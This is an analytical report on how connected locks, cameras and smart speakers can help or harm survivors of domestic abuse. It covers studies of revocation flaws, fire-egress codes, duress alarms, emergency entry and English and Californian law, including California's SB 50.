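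This sequence explains why the published advice conflicts. Some researchers want devices to delete their history regularly, so that an abuser cannot find traces of an escape plan. Others want a permanent history, so that he cannot erase the evidence. Each recommendation is right for some stage of the same relationship. Alshehri and Ben Salem suggest that a device might change modes when it detects possible abuse, much as a home hub switches between "home" and "away". They leave open what should trigger the change, whether someone could prevent it, and whom the device should contact.

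They ask for five properties in a device. Its protections should cover all the phases and be transparent to the people in the home. Partners should have equal access by default. Safety features should preserve privacy, and reliability should come before convenience, so that the system treats a request to revoke someone's access as urgent.

Equal access and urgent revocation are hard to combine. If either partner can remove the other immediately, whoever acts first keeps control. If removal requires both to agree, a survivor needs her abuser's consent. August's current software takes the first approach, letting one co-owner demote another at any time. Making both partners owners gives each the power to exclude someone, but doesn't establish when it is right to use that power.

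Alshehri and Ben Salem are more optimistic about the last phase, where they say current cybersecurity measures may be good enough. But their paper cites tests in which most devices failed to end a former user's access promptly.

### Removed users who could still get in

Ho, Leung and colleagues (2016) reported the best-known early tests of locks in *Smart Locks*. They examined five models then on sale and considered attackers including a person whose access the owner revokes, such as an evicted tenant or a former spouse.

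Four of the locks had no internet connection of their own and relied on users' phones to relay updates from the maker's servers. When an owner removed a user, the removed person's own phone was supposed to relay that update to the lock. If that phone stayed offline, the Danalock never received the update, even when other people later used the lock with their own phones. The owner's app still showed that the removal had worked. The removed person's visits could also be missing from the log, because the lock relied on the same phone to upload them.

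| Lock tested by Ho and colleagues | Connection to the servers | Could a removed user keep access? | Could automatic unlocking open the door wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Through users' phones | No, but someone with a stolen phone could | Yes |
| Danalock | Through users' phones | Yes | Yes |
| Kevo | Through users' phones | Yes | Yes |
| Okidokeys | Through users' phones | Yes, in some cases only briefly | Had no such feature when tested |
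| Lockitron | Directly, over Wi-Fi | No | Had no such feature |

Lockitron avoided the problem because its servers checked every request before the lock moved. However, an internet or server failure could leave legitimate users unable to open the door electronically. People could still open all five locks without the app, using a physical key from outside or turning the lock by hand from inside.

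Cameras and doorbells had similar flaws. For *Never Ending Story* (2020), Janes, Crawford and OConnor tested 19 popular models available in 2019, using two phones and no special skills. They opened the video on one phone, used the other to change the password or remove the first phone's user, and timed how long the video kept playing. Sixteen of the 19 models failed at least one test.

Three of the 16 devices in that much-quoted total, two Ring doorbells and a TP-Link camera, cut off the video within ten minutes. The other 13 left it running for more than half an hour in at least one test. Of the 13 devices that supported separate accounts, eight still showed video half an hour after the owner had removed the viewer. After a password change, four devices still let someone using the old login look through past events or control who had access, as well as watch the video.

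Removed users could keep watching because separate servers controlled access and video. One server kept the list of permitted users and issued temporary passes, while another sent video to anyone with a pass. Removing a user changed the list but did not cancel the pass, which could remain valid for hours or days. Manufacturers had argued that cutting off access immediately would make their products slower, but Janes and colleagues found that Arlo, Blink and D-Link cameras did so with no noticeable loss of speed.

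They also found that twelve apps displayed the list of shared accounts incorrectly, which may be more troubling for survivors. A woman who removed her former partner and then checked the list could have concluded that he was gone while he was still watching her. An access agent that relies on the same list would give her the same false reassurance, and would probably sound more confident than the app.

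Some companies fixed such faults quickly. Ring changed its app in January 2020 so that a new password ended existing sessions. But the wider problem remained. In *Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT*, Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2022) studied ten devices that rely on phones for their internet connection, including locks from August, Yale, Level, Kwikset and Schlage, and found serious vulnerabilities in all ten. Depending on the product, a temporary user might keep access permanently, pass it on to others or gain greater powers.

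Ho and colleagues had recommended letting any legitimate user's phone bring the lock up to date, so that a removed person could delay the update but not block it forever. In some of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues carried out, however, the removed user kept access even after the lock had received the update, because the maker's cloud and the lock store different information. In their model, the cloud records a person's identity, how that person proves it, their role, their permissions, and who gave them access. The lock records only a secret credential and a few attributes. If the link between a credential and a person is lost when the cloud's record is translated into the lock's, the cloud can remove the person while the lock goes on accepting the credential.

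These attacks took more skill than the camera tests, because Zhou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could take apart and rewrite the phone app. Most abusive partners couldn't do that, though the husband in the New Jersey case was a network engineer. Seven manufacturers acknowledged the reports, and four had fixed their products by the time the paper appeared, including August, Yale and Level.

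The paper also reports that in 2022, August and Yale let only administrators operate the lock by app without an internet connection, while Level, Kwikset and Schlage let guests do so too. During an internet outage, a woman with a guest account on an August lock would have been unable to operate it by app, while her partner, as administrator, still could. Restricting offline use to administrators makes it easier to shut out a former guest, but it also disadvantages a resident who has only a guest account.

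The models in these studies are now old, and many have received new software or are no longer sold. Newer research suggests that this type of fault persists. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes how a guest of a Tuya smart home receives two keys, one for remote control and one for use nearby. Nearby commands need only the local key, so a guest is fully removed only if the device stops accepting that key as well. Nino, Minning and Guan (2026), in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance*, found that in a home using the Matter standard, a technically skilled partner or landlord could turn a brief visit into lasting hidden control.

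Almost all of this work treats faster and more complete removal of access as an improvement, which it is for the woman whose violent husband has moved out. But the old Danalock's failure could have helped the woman at the shops whose partner has just told the assistant to delete her code, because her phone might still have opened the door. Better revocation makes the decision to revoke matter more, because the person who has lost access has less time to object and fewer ways around it.

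### Who people think should have access

To set sensible permissions in advance, makers need to know what households want. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports an online survey of 425 American adults. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities, such as seeing which lights are on, and said whether each of six people should be able to use it: a spouse, a teenager, a younger child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. They could answer "always", "never" or "sometimes", and those who chose "sometimes" explained when. They also considered whether permission should depend on the time of day, the person's location or age, who else was at home, and several other circumstances.

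Nearly all of them wanted a spouse to be able to use every capability at any time, except deleting the device's log. They were much more selective about other people, and their answers varied between functions of the same device, especially for doors and voice assistants. He, Golla and colleagues conclude that makers should set permissions for each capability, because permission for a whole device is too crude. They contrast a babysitter who unlocks the door from inside with one who creates a standing rule to unlock it whenever anyone rings. An app may present both as control of the lock, but the rule keeps running after the babysitter goes home.

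The survey gives some support for treating a partner's access as normal and its removal as unusual. It also suggests that people see the log as different from the rest of the device, perhaps because deleting it conceals everything else. But only about 19 of the 425 participants considered each of the 22 capabilities. More importantly, participants were describing a spouse in ordinary circumstances, and even a sincere wish to give a spouse permanent access may change within a month. The survey did not cover what should happen after one spouse moves out, or who should decide whether that has happened.

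Not everyone in a home has a say in the settings. *We Just Use What They Give Us*, based on an online survey and one-hour interviews, distinguishes "pilot" users, who add new functions to a smart home, from "passenger" users, who do not. It found that this arrangement was common in homes with several users and that the devices tended to reflect the pilot's values. In most homes this is probably an ordinary division of household tasks, but after a quarrel the passenger may have to learn an unfamiliar system while the pilot already knows where every setting is.

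Recent products can make that harder by spreading the controls across several apps. One participant in *Control in Context* (2026) by Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues noticed that a device's history appeared in the Nest app but not in Google Home. The same participant had created a routine in another company's app that their wife couldn't change, according to the slides for a talk on the paper. Neither remark is about abuse. But a woman who looked only in Google Home might conclude that there was no history, and a partner who had set a door to lock at ten could leave her unable to change the rule.

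Researchers were designing smart homes for several residents by 2019, when Zeng and Roesner published *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, which included a study in people's homes. The residents in such studies are usually partners, relatives or housemates. A live-in nanny or carer is also a resident, but one whose employer controls the devices.

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in Britain about cameras and speakers with AI features, both in their employers' homes and in their own. All 18 were concerned about cameras at work. One had worked in a home with a camera in her bedroom. She had seen an employer slap a colleague whom the employer had watched on camera using a phone, and she handed over her own phone at once when the employer demanded it. The study did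 not cover locks, and the researchers did not inspect devices or speak to employers, so the findings show how the workers experienced surveillance, not how the systems were set up.

AI features made some workers feel judged as well as watched. A camera that detects crying can also show how long the nanny took to respond, and workers feared that employers would use such alerts to measure their performance. One worker found a predecessor's name still stored in the employer's speaker and asked, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" Devices in a home may keep a person's data after that person loses access, and several workers wanted employers to delete it when a job ends. A survivor who needs to prove that her husband entered the house wants the record kept, so no single retention rule would suit both her and the workers.

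Some workers saw a benefit in monitoring, because footage could protect them in a dispute over a child's care. One persuaded an employer to move a camera out of a bedroom, but others asked for changes without success. Workers recruited from abroad had particular reason to keep quiet, since several feared losing their job, their visa or future work if they refused a placement with intrusive surveillance.

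Most participants had more control in their own homes, but men often held the main administrative role. One participant's father had bought the cameras, and only he could manage, delete or share the recordings. This agrees with the research Slupska and Tanczer cite on men and smart home setup, although 18 interviews are too few to show how common the pattern is.

The study has implications for doors, though it did not cover them. An employer has an ordinary reason to delete a nanny's code on her last day, but if she lives in, deleting it may shut her out of the place where she sleeps and keeps her belongings. The commands "The cleaner has left, remove her" and "the nanny has left, remove her" could look almost identical to an access agent, and a "guest" label on an account would not show which person had somewhere else to go.

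### Checks on unlocking, locking and removal

Ho and colleagues wrote that a lock should lock or unlock only when an authorised user intends it to. But they grouped their attacks into avoiding having one's access removed or logged, and unwanted unlocking, with no category for unwanted locking. He, Golla and colleagues also mention unwanted unlocking by a burglar, who might ask a voice assistant to unlock the front door by speaking through a cracked window.

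Alexa's PIN rule and SimpliSafe's ban on unlocking by voice both guard against intruders. Under either rule, a man can use his voice to lock his partner out more easily than someone inside can use theirs to let her in. This may delay her only a few seconds if she has a working key or door code, but it could keep her outside if he has deleted her code.

The power to remove someone is separate and belongs to the account owner or, in many apartment buildings, to the manager. When He, Golla and colleagues examined Apple's HomeKit in 2018, it offered an alternative to removal. The person inviting others could give them full control or view-only access, and choose whether they could operate devices remotely or only locally. A local-only setting would let a partner use the door while he lives there and stop him from operating it from a new flat, without removing him. But the person who sent the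 invitation chose the setting, so it could restrict an invited user who moved out but not an owner who did.

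## Building-safety rules and emergency procedures

Accounts and permissions control who can get into a home, while fire safety rules are mostly about getting out. Those rules are the same for an owner, a guest and someone with no account. If the man in the opening example bolts the front door from his hotel while the woman is in the kitchen, they should determine whether she can still get out.

### Which homes must have free egress

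The United States has no national building code, so states and cities adopt model codes, often with changes. Most new houses come under the International Residential Code, which covers detached houses, duplexes and townhouses. Section R311.2, as quoted on The Building Code Forum, requires each dwelling to have at least one egress door, or exit, that people can open from inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort". A PIN is special knowledge, and logging in to an app takes effort, so a lock on that door would break the rule if residents could open it from inside only with a code or a phone.

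For apartment buildings and hotels, the International Code Council's *2021 International Building Code* (2021) generally requires a single motion to release every latch and lock on the door. Homes get some leeway on the number of motions. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-54A-1010*, part of that state's fire code, allows a deadbolt or security chain on the door of a small dwelling as long as people inside can open it without a key or tool. Doors can still be locked against intruders. According to the International Code Council's *2021 IBC Commentary Normal Locking Arrangements* (2022), the outside can require a key, card, fob or code if the inside requires no key, tool or special knowledge.

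The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes a separate code, NFPA 101. A 2013 printout of NFPA's *Chapter 24 One And Two Family Dwellings* bans locking any door on an escape route in a way that stops people from leaving while the building is occupied. It also requires most bedrooms and living areas to have a second way out, such as a window that opens without a key. According to iDigHardware (2016), a website about door hardware, NFPA 101 allows one extra lock on the door of an apartment or hotel room if the lock opens from inside without a key or tool and is no more than 48 inches above the floor.

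The American rules are weakest in older houses, where some front doors have a deadbolt that needs a key from the inside as well as the outside. Fire Engineering's *Construction Concerns* describes one such lock that a local official might accept under NFPA 101 because it had been there for decades. Few officials see the inside of a private home's front door anyway.

England's rules leave a wider gap. HM Government's *Approved Document B* (2026), the official fire safety guidance for dwellings, is intended to ensure that everyone can escape without outside help. Yet its section on houses does not require the front door to open without a key, and it allows key locks on escape windows. In flats, doors on escape routes should have simple fastenings that work without a key, but a note exempts each flat's entrance door. Only the general advice that doors should be readily openable applies to that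 door. A 2026 consultation proposed many changes to the document but none to these paragraphs. Building regulations also apply mainly to new work, so older houses can keep their existing locks.

Other fire safety law may fill part of the gap for flats. Landlords Guild's *Locks on apartment doors* interprets the Fire Safety Order 2005 as requiring keyless exit through any flat door that opens onto a shared hallway, though this is a landlords' organisation's opinion, not a court ruling. The London Fire Brigade's *Security Doors and Other Security Measures for Premises* (2022) says fire escape doors must open from inside without a key, and rejects even a key in a glass-fronted box beside the door. But the brigade acknowledges that it has no power to enforce its preferred standards in homes.

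British lock standards describe products and leave the choice to whoever fits the door. *BS 10621*, from the national standards body BSI, compares three types of lock. A BS 3621 lock needs a key on both sides. A BS 8621 lock needs a key outside but has a handle or thumb-turn inside, so people can leave without a key. A BS 10621 lock normally works the same way, but someone can switch it to a secure mode that prevents exit. BSI's *BS 8621:2017*, amended in 2024, covers mechanically operated locks, so a buyer should not assume that a lock's conformity extends to a motor added later.

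The secure mode is meant for a house that everyone has left. An earlier version of the standard, BSI's *Thief resistant dual mode lock assembly*, covered only dwellings with another escape route. American codes have a similar exception for certain other buildings. Codes in Context's *Key-Operated Locking Devices* (2024) explains that the main doors of these buildings may have key-operated locks on the inside for use when the building or space is unoccupied. A caretaker can check the rooms before locking up, but a home assistant can only guess whether anyone is inside, and may miss a woman asleep upstairs with her phone switched off.

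### Fail-safe and fail-secure locks

When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks, while a fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside. People can still get out through a fail-secure lock in a fire, because on a well-designed door the inside handle pulls back the latch mechanically, whatever the electronics are doing. NSI, a British body that certifies security installers, gives the example of a hotel room, where a guest needs a keycard to get in but only turns the handle to leave. Door Security + Safety's *Changes to UL 294* (2022) calls this a normal locking arrangement, as opposed to the special ones that can hold people inside.

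The security researcher Troy Hunt has been planning connected locks for a family house and is trying the design on the laundry door first. In *Weekly Update 518*, Hunt (2026) lists four requirements: mains power, a door that stays locked during a power cut, control that doesn't depend on the cloud, and a manual override for getting out in a fire.

A magnetic lock has no latch for a handle to pull back. An electromagnet holds the door shut while current flows, so people can leave only if something cuts the current. For this reason, HM Government's guidance on escape routes in flats says electrically powered locks should release when the fire alarm operates, the power or the system fails, or someone uses an emergency control on the inside. NSI warns against adding a magnet to a door that already has an escape handle, because a person would then have to press a button and turn the handle, and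 the second action can delay escape in smoke or panic.

The table shows how three locks behave in four common failures. The switchable lock is a mechanical BS 10621 model left in its secure mode.

| Event | Battery-powered deadbolt with a thumb-turn | Switchable lock in secure mode | Magnetic lock on the main door of a block of flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Still works at the door; opens by hand from inside | No exit | Releases for people on both sides, once any backup supply runs out |
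| Dead battery | Bolt stays where it was; opens by hand from inside, but needs a physical key outside | No exit | No change until the mains fails, then releases at once if the backup battery is dead |
| Lost internet connection | Remote commands fail; thumb-turn works, and usually the keypad too | No exit | Usually stays locked from outside; the inside control still works |
| Fire alarm | Nothing happens unless someone has linked the alarm to the lock; opens by hand from inside | No exit | Releases if the building's alarm is connected to it |

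In every row, the woman in the kitchen can open the deadbolt with its thumb-turn and leave. The thumb-turn protects her better than any rule in the assistant's software could. But if she is at the shops without a physical key, a dead battery locks her out just as a deleted code would.

The switchable lock is the dangerous one, even though electronic failures don't affect it. If a manufacturer motorised the switch, one remote command could trap people inside, and they could not undo it during a fire. Similarly, for mechanical locks, the London Fire Brigade accepts a mortise night latch on an escape door only if a key on the outside cannot disable it. Free egress has to hold in every state of the lock, whatever the owner wants, so the rule is unusually easy to test.

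Whether a fire alarm releases the magnetic lock on the main door depends on the building. HM Government's guidance does not normally expect a block of flats to have a communal fire alarm, because fire-resisting walls and floors should contain a fire in the flat where it started. A smoke alarm in one kitchen may therefore have no effect on the main door, and residents would leave by using the emergency control beside it. When the lock does release, anyone can enter, so a man whose fob no longer works could walk in from the street during a power cut, though he would still have to get through the door of the flat.

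### Doors that delay or prevent exit

Staff in some buildings have good reasons to stop people from leaving immediately. When someone pushes a door with a delayed-exit lock, an alarm sounds and the door stays shut, typically for 15 seconds under American codes, so that staff can reach a patient or a shoplifter. Nurseries, care homes and mental-health units may also control their exits. NSI says emergency exits should have electronic exit control only in exceptional cases.

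The safeguards are demanding. Under the code of practice that NSI describes, an installer must assess each door separately, record the reasons for the design and match the hardware to the right standard. People must still be able to get out with a single action, and the lock must release when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. Washington State permits locks without a delayed release in some assisted-living and residential treatment facilities, subject to conditions, the first of which concerns residents' clinical needs. All these places have trained staff present who can help people leave.

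A private home has the same problems but almost none of the safeguards. A husband may be afraid that his wife, who has dementia, will walk into traffic at night. A parent may find that a two-year-old can open the thumb-turn lock. People often fit a second bolt near the top of the door, but the 48-inch height limit in NFPA 101 would rule this out on an apartment door, and the bolt could trap an adult who cannot reach it. In a house with a key-operated lock, the parent might keep the key on a hook by the door, but this fails if somebody moves the key.

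Requests to stop someone from leaving can be sympathetic, but an abuser can make them too. "She gets confused and wanders, so don't let the door open from inside" could be true, or it could be the start of confinement. An access agent has only the word of the person asking, without the clinical assessment a care home can consult. A chime when the door opens is usually better than a lock because it alerts people who can help without trapping anyone inside. It also alerts a controlling partner who is home that she is leaving, though this is less useful to him than an alert on his phone at work.

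### Getting emergency crews in

A woman who has collapsed upstairs needs somebody to get in, so free egress does not help her. The London Fire Brigade expects its crews to breach a security door with hand-held tools and operate the inside fastening through the hole. It therefore discourages locking bars and reinforcement around the lock, although survivors of abuse may need that kind of reinforcement.

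This conflict arises in England's sanctuary schemes, which fit stronger doors, better locks and alarms so that survivors can stay in their own homes. *Sanctuary Schemes Process Evaluation Report* (Beaton, Ince and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that sanctuary accommodation supported 27,200 people in the year to March 2025, more than any other form of safe accommodation. Better reporting may account for some of the recent growth in capacity.

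An older government guide, *Sanctuary Schemes for Households at Risk of Domestic Violence*, deals with the conflict mainly by planning ahead. Some homes get a sanctuary room, usually the main bedroom, with a reinforced door where the survivor can wait for help. Its locks have thumb-turns on the inside. The room should have a second exit and, if possible, be at the front of the property, where firefighters can reach it. The scheme's coordinator tells the fire and ambulance services about the room, the reinforced doors and any window grilles.

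A connected lock can let emergency crews in faster. A resident who has fallen could open the door by phone, or a daughter in another city could open it for her, so the crew would not have to break in. But it is hard to confirm who is outside. An abusive former partner can tell an assistant through the doorbell that he is a paramedic, and he may know the resident's medical history well enough to be convincing. Calling the emergency service back would be a better check than anything he says.

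Automatic unlocking removes even that check. Amazon's *Alexa Emergency Assist* can recognise the sound of a smoke alarm or breaking glass and send an alert to the user's phone. The user can then listen to a clip or open a live connection to the speaker from anywhere. A household could easily add a rule that unlocks the front door whenever the smoke alarm sounds. Such a rule could save time if the person inside were unconscious, and the London Fire Brigade warns that security doors can significantly delay crews getting in.

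Unlocking the door whenever an alarm sounds would also give an abuser a way to open it. A system that identifies an alarm by its sound might respond to a recording played through the letterbox. A man who still has access to the home's hub might be able to trigger a test alarm from his phone. He may also have started a real fire, and if he lit it at the front door, he could be standing there when the lock opened. The sanctuary guide's precautions against arson include sealed or fire-resistant letterboxes and, where there have been direct threats, mains-wired smoke alarms and possibly sprinklers.

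Automatic unlocking does little for people who are awake and mobile, since they can already get out using the thumb-turn. It mainly helps people who cannot reach the door. An elderly man living alone might sensibly accept the risk that a false alarm will unlock his door, while a woman hiding from a violent former husband probably would not. The right setting can therefore differ between neighbouring flats, for reasons only the residents are likely to know.

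### Calling for help

Asking a smart speaker for help may not reach the emergency services. According to Amazon's *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist*, Alexa does not support calls to 911 by default. Subscribers who say "call for help" reach an agent at a response centre, who can request police, fire or ambulance services. Someone who cannot speak can start the call by typing in the app. The service is available only in the 50 US states, according to Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs*, and a speaker cannot make the call during a power cut or an internet outage.

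Tom's Guide's *Can Amazon Alexa call 911?* explains that, without a subscription, saying "I need help" makes Alexa try to call and text a single emergency contact. According to Android Authority, the contact cannot be 911, and Alexa sends a message telling the person they have been chosen. If the woman set up the speaker herself, she may well have named her partner years before she had any reason to fear him. If he set it up, the contact may be his brother. Her request for help could therefore reach her partner or someone who will call him.

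The paid service has a similar problem. It automatically notifies up to 25 emergency contacts when someone places a call. This helps when an older person has fallen, because the family finds out immediately, but a notice on her partner's phone could be disastrous for a woman calling quietly from the bathroom. Both services were designed for accidents, where everyone on the contact list wants to help the caller.

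A duress signal is a code or phrase that lets someone secretly call for help while appearing to comply with a demand. It is meant for use when the dangerous person is in the room. If a man makes his former partner open the door, she could enter a special PIN that unlocks it as usual and also alerts a monitoring centre. To protect her, the system must otherwise behave exactly as it would with her normal code. A spoken confirmation, an unfamiliar light or an entry in a shared activity log could reveal the alert to him. An account owner who can see the list of codes may know about the signal before she uses it.

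False duress alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose a household enters its door code six times a day, and one entry in a thousand is a slip that happens to match the duress code. If someone needed the signal once in ten years, responders would also attend about 22 false alarms in that time, and might come to treat the address as a nuisance. A duress code that looks nothing like the normal one would cause fewer slips, but a woman whose partner is shouting at her would find it harder to remember. A false alarm is also worse for her than for most people, because an officer at the door may reveal to her partner that the signal exists.

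Practice would help with both problems. Amazon lets people test its helpline with a spoken command, though a woman who lives with her abuser may find it hard to say it without being overheard. Beaton and colleagues found that survivors valued having time to practise with their security equipment, and that how installers treated them mattered as much as the equipment itself.

Whoever receives the signal also has to decide whether to send the police. Richmond Council's *Safety First Scheme*, in London, gives domestic abuse victims an alarm linked to the police control room, free for at least six months. Many survivors would presumably welcome that, but Beaton and colleagues found that some feared police involvement would make the abuse escalate. Others were reluctant because of how the police had treated them before, such as communicating poorly or failing to respond when an abuser broke bail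 conditions or a court order. Where people had to go through the police or report the abuse to get sanctuary measures, these fears sometimes affected whether they accepted them.

The evaluation is based on interviews with 19 survivors, and its national survey went to councils, so it cannot show how common this reluctance is. Even so, these accounts are a reason for an assistant not to call the police on its own initiative. If officers come and leave without arresting anyone, the victim may be alone with a man who blames her for the call. An assistant that listened for signs of violence would add to that risk by making mistakes. But waiting for her to confirm that she wants an ambulance can be fatal, since she cannot answer while she is being strangled. Letting her choose in advance, and in private, who should receive the signal and what they should do would respect what she knows about her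 own danger. The choice would need to be easy to change, because a friend she trusts now may later side with him.

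## Laws on entry, exclusion and removal of access

Whoever sets up a connected lock usually becomes its account owner, but the right to live in a home comes from housing and family law. In both England and California, the man in the opening example needs a court order to keep the woman out if she is his wife or a joint tenant, but he can delete her code without one because he controls the account.

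### Who has a right to live in the home

In England and Wales, sole owners have no right to shut a spouse out of the home. Men's Advice Line (2026), a service for male victims of domestic abuse, tells them that a husband, wife or civil partner has as much right to live there as they do. *Occupation orders for sole owners and their married or civil partners*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, calls this entitlement "home rights", which normally end on divorce unless a court has extended them. In California, section 753 of the Family Code also prevents either spouse from excluding the other from their dwelling without a court order, even if only one of them owns it.

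Unmarried partners have much less protection. According to Shelter's *Occupation orders if one partner is the sole owner*, an unmarried partner in England who owns no share of the home has no right to live there unless a court grants one. The court's order lasts up to six months, and the court can extend it once, for up to six more. Someone who has lived in a partner's house for ten years may therefore have a weaker claim than someone who has just married the owner. In *Angela v Robert*, a woman changed the locks on her flat to keep out her partner of 16 years. If they had been married, he would probably have had a right to stay until a court decided otherwise.

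| Person living in the home | England | California |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse who is not on the deeds | Can stay until divorce or a court order | Can stay unless a court orders otherwise |
| Unmarried partner who is not on the deeds or lease | No right to stay without a share in the property or a court order | No right from the relationship alone, but may count as a tenant |
| Joint tenant | Only a court can exclude them | Only a court can exclude them |
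| Lodger living with the landlord | Landlord must give notice but needs no court order | Landlord must give a sole lodger written notice, but needs no court eviction |
| Adult child in a parent's home | Usually there by permission, which parents can end with reasonable notice | Depends on whether the child is a tenant, a lodger or a guest |

Documents can mislead anyone who applies these rules quickly. An unmarried partner who helped pay for a house may own a share of it without appearing on the deeds. Conversely, being listed on a tenancy as a "permitted occupier" does not make someone a tenant, according to the *Relationship breakdown and tenancies FAQ* from Nearly Legal, an English housing-law site. An access agent that searched a lease for a person's name could find it and still be wrong about that person's rights.

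Joint tenants and joint owners are the simplest case. Shelter's *Relationship breakdown for joint tenants* says no joint tenant can exclude another without a court order, and Thurrock Council's *If you're experiencing a relationship breakdown* says neither partner may change the locks. *Changing the locks on the family home following separation*, a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson, adds that a co-owner who finds the locks changed can hire a locksmith to change them again. This works less well with a connected lock, because the locksmith can replace the lock but can't make the co-owner an owner of the account that runs the cameras and alarm.

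The legal status of lodgers and adult children is harder to determine. Shelter's *Eviction of lodgers* defines a lodger as someone who lives in the landlord's home and shares a kitchen, bathroom or living room. In California, a court may regard a grown son as a tenant even if his parents assume he is a guest, especially if he has been paying rent. It may be lawful for a landlord to delete a lodger's door code after the notice period ends, but unlawful for him to delete his wife's.

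### How a court excludes someone

An English court can make an occupation order under the Family Law Act 1996 to decide temporarily who lives in a home. The court can require one partner to leave, to stay out of the surrounding streets, or to let the other back in. Shelter explains that the court can suspend a sole owner's right to live in the home but cannot end it.

For married couples, the court must make an order if the applicant or a child is likely to suffer significant harm without one, unless the order would probably cause the other partner or a child at least as much harm. Suppose a husband has spent months using alerts from the door to question his wife whenever she goes out. Harm includes ill-treatment that is not physical, so the court could weigh the harm to her from this questioning against the harm to him from having to stay with his brother. It would also consider both partners'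 money, housing needs and conduct.

English judges can make an occupation order before the other partner knows about the application, because a hearing may come too late for someone in immediate danger. They are cautious, though, about removing people from their homes without hearing their side. A senior police officer can act sooner by issuing a notice that makes a suspected abuser leave the home or forbids him to shut the victim out. The case then goes to a magistrates' court, normally within 48 hours.

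A newer English order, the domestic abuse protection order, can last as long as the court thinks necessary. Michelmores' *Changes to protection orders under the Domestic Abuse Act 2021* says it can bar someone from coming within a set distance of the victim's home, and that breaching it can mean five years in prison. The Home Office (2025) said these orders protected more than 1,000 victims in their first year. But in January 2026 they were available only in certain areas, according to a minister's written answer, *Domestic Abuse Protection Orders* (Phillips, 2026). Family Law's *Specialist rape teams to be in every police force by 2027* (2026) and Today's Family Lawyer's *Police rape and sexual offence team rollout accelerated* reported that the government announced money in September for specialist teams in up to ten police forces.

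In California, a police officer can ask a judge for an emergency protective order at any hour. It lasts a week at most, which gives the victim time to apply for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant the restraining order on her testimony alone, before her partner has had a chance to respond.

She must show more to have him excluded from a shared home at that early stage. Under section 6321 of the Family Code, she must show that she has some legal claim to stay there, that he has assaulted or threatened to assault her or someone in her care, and that harm would otherwise follow. If a husband has only tampered with the lock and read its log, the judge may order him to stop, but he can probably stay in the house until a full hearing. At that hearing, the judge can exclude him after finding that physical or emotional harm is likely, even if there has been no assault or threat.

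None of these orders changes a lock's settings, so somebody has to take the order to whoever controls the account. In the New Jersey case, the husband was barred from the house but could still operate its lights and thermostat.

### California's device protection requests

California's SB 50, in force since 1 January 2026, lets a survivor send a company a device protection request, which asks it to end an abuser's access to a connected device or the account behind it. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Connected devices* (2025), allows the survivor to apply in person or through a representative. "Survivor" includes someone who cares for a victim, such as the mother of an abused child, provided she is not accused of the abuse herself. The request can be based on domestic violence, false imprisonment, human trafficking or one of many sexual offences, even if nobody has been convicted.

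A request must identify the device and the person to remove, and include proof of the abuse and proof that the survivor has exclusive legal possession or control of the device. Proof of abuse can be a restraining order, a police report or another official record, or a signed affidavit from a doctor, therapist, social worker or victim-services provider. The affidavit matters for people who are afraid to involve the police. Proof of possession or control may be a divorce decree, a protective order or another document indicating exclusive use or control.

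Within two business days of receiving a complete request, the company must either cut off the perpetrator's access and tell the survivor it has done so, or explain how to wipe the device so that no account controls it any longer, for instance by restoring its factory settings. The reset must work for a person who is physically near the device and has no PIN or password.

The second option weakened the bill. The version examined in April 2025 in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Connected devices* (2025) required companies to cut off access. By July, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Connected devices* (2025) described resets as a fallback for when that was technically impossible, as did an Assembly floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 50* (2025), in September. But the enacted law contains no such condition, and the Senate Rules Committee's *Connected devices* (2025) acknowledged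 that the Assembly's amendments "loosen the obligations" on companies. A court could rely on the committees' explanations to restore the condition. Until one does, a company that finds instructions cheaper than account changes has a good argument for sending only instructions. Amazon's *California Device Protection Request* lists both outcomes but doesn't say when Amazon will choose each.

The company may not charge a fee, ask another user to approve the request, or refuse because the account has overdue payments. It must keep the survivor's documents confidential and dispose of them within 90 days, though it may keep a record that she met the conditions.

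The company also may not tell the perpetrator that it has ended his access, or disclose the survivor's new account to him. An earlier draft would have required the company to tell her when it planned to notify him. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Connected devices* (2025) replaced this with a ban on notifying him at all. The ban gives her some time, but he will find out when he opens the app and sees that the lock is missing, so she still needs a plan for his reaction.

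A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device. Public prosecutors or the survivor can sue, and a survivor who wins keeps the penalty. A perpetrator who keeps using access after the company has ended it is also liable. Media and technology companies asked for a penalty per request instead, because one security system may include many cameras. For a violation affecting every device in a home with one lock and seven cameras, their change would have cut the maximum penalty from $20,000 to $2,500. The bill's author, Senator Angelique Ashby, replied that the abuse happens at the device level.

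SB 50's definition of access covers both sending commands and obtaining data. A company would not have ended a man's access if it removed him from its list of users but left his video stream running, as many cameras did in the 2020 tests. His access should also count as continuing if an AI assistant still holds a valid token from his account.

SB 50 excludes parts that depend entirely on another device for their internet connection and that nobody can access or disconnect separately, which might describe a basic lock attached to a hub. It also excludes devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports, even though a front-door lock can outlast its software. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Connected consumer products* (2026), on a later bill, notes that manufacturers do not have to tell buyers how long they will support a device. A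 buyer therefore cannot know how long SB 50 will cover her lock.

SB 50 puts its duties on the "account manager", the person or company that provides user accounts and decides who has access. If a man runs a free home-automation program such as Home Assistant on his own computer, he may himself be the account manager, and the duties would then fall on him.

Survivors also need to know that the procedure exists. Casey Gwinn, whose organisation Alliance for HOPE International co-sponsored the bill, told Local News Matters that nobody was paid to help survivors file requests. The state's Department of Justice planned to hire one permanent analyst, partly for this purpose. A survivor whose lock, hub and speaker come from different makers could have to file three requests, each with the same painful documents.

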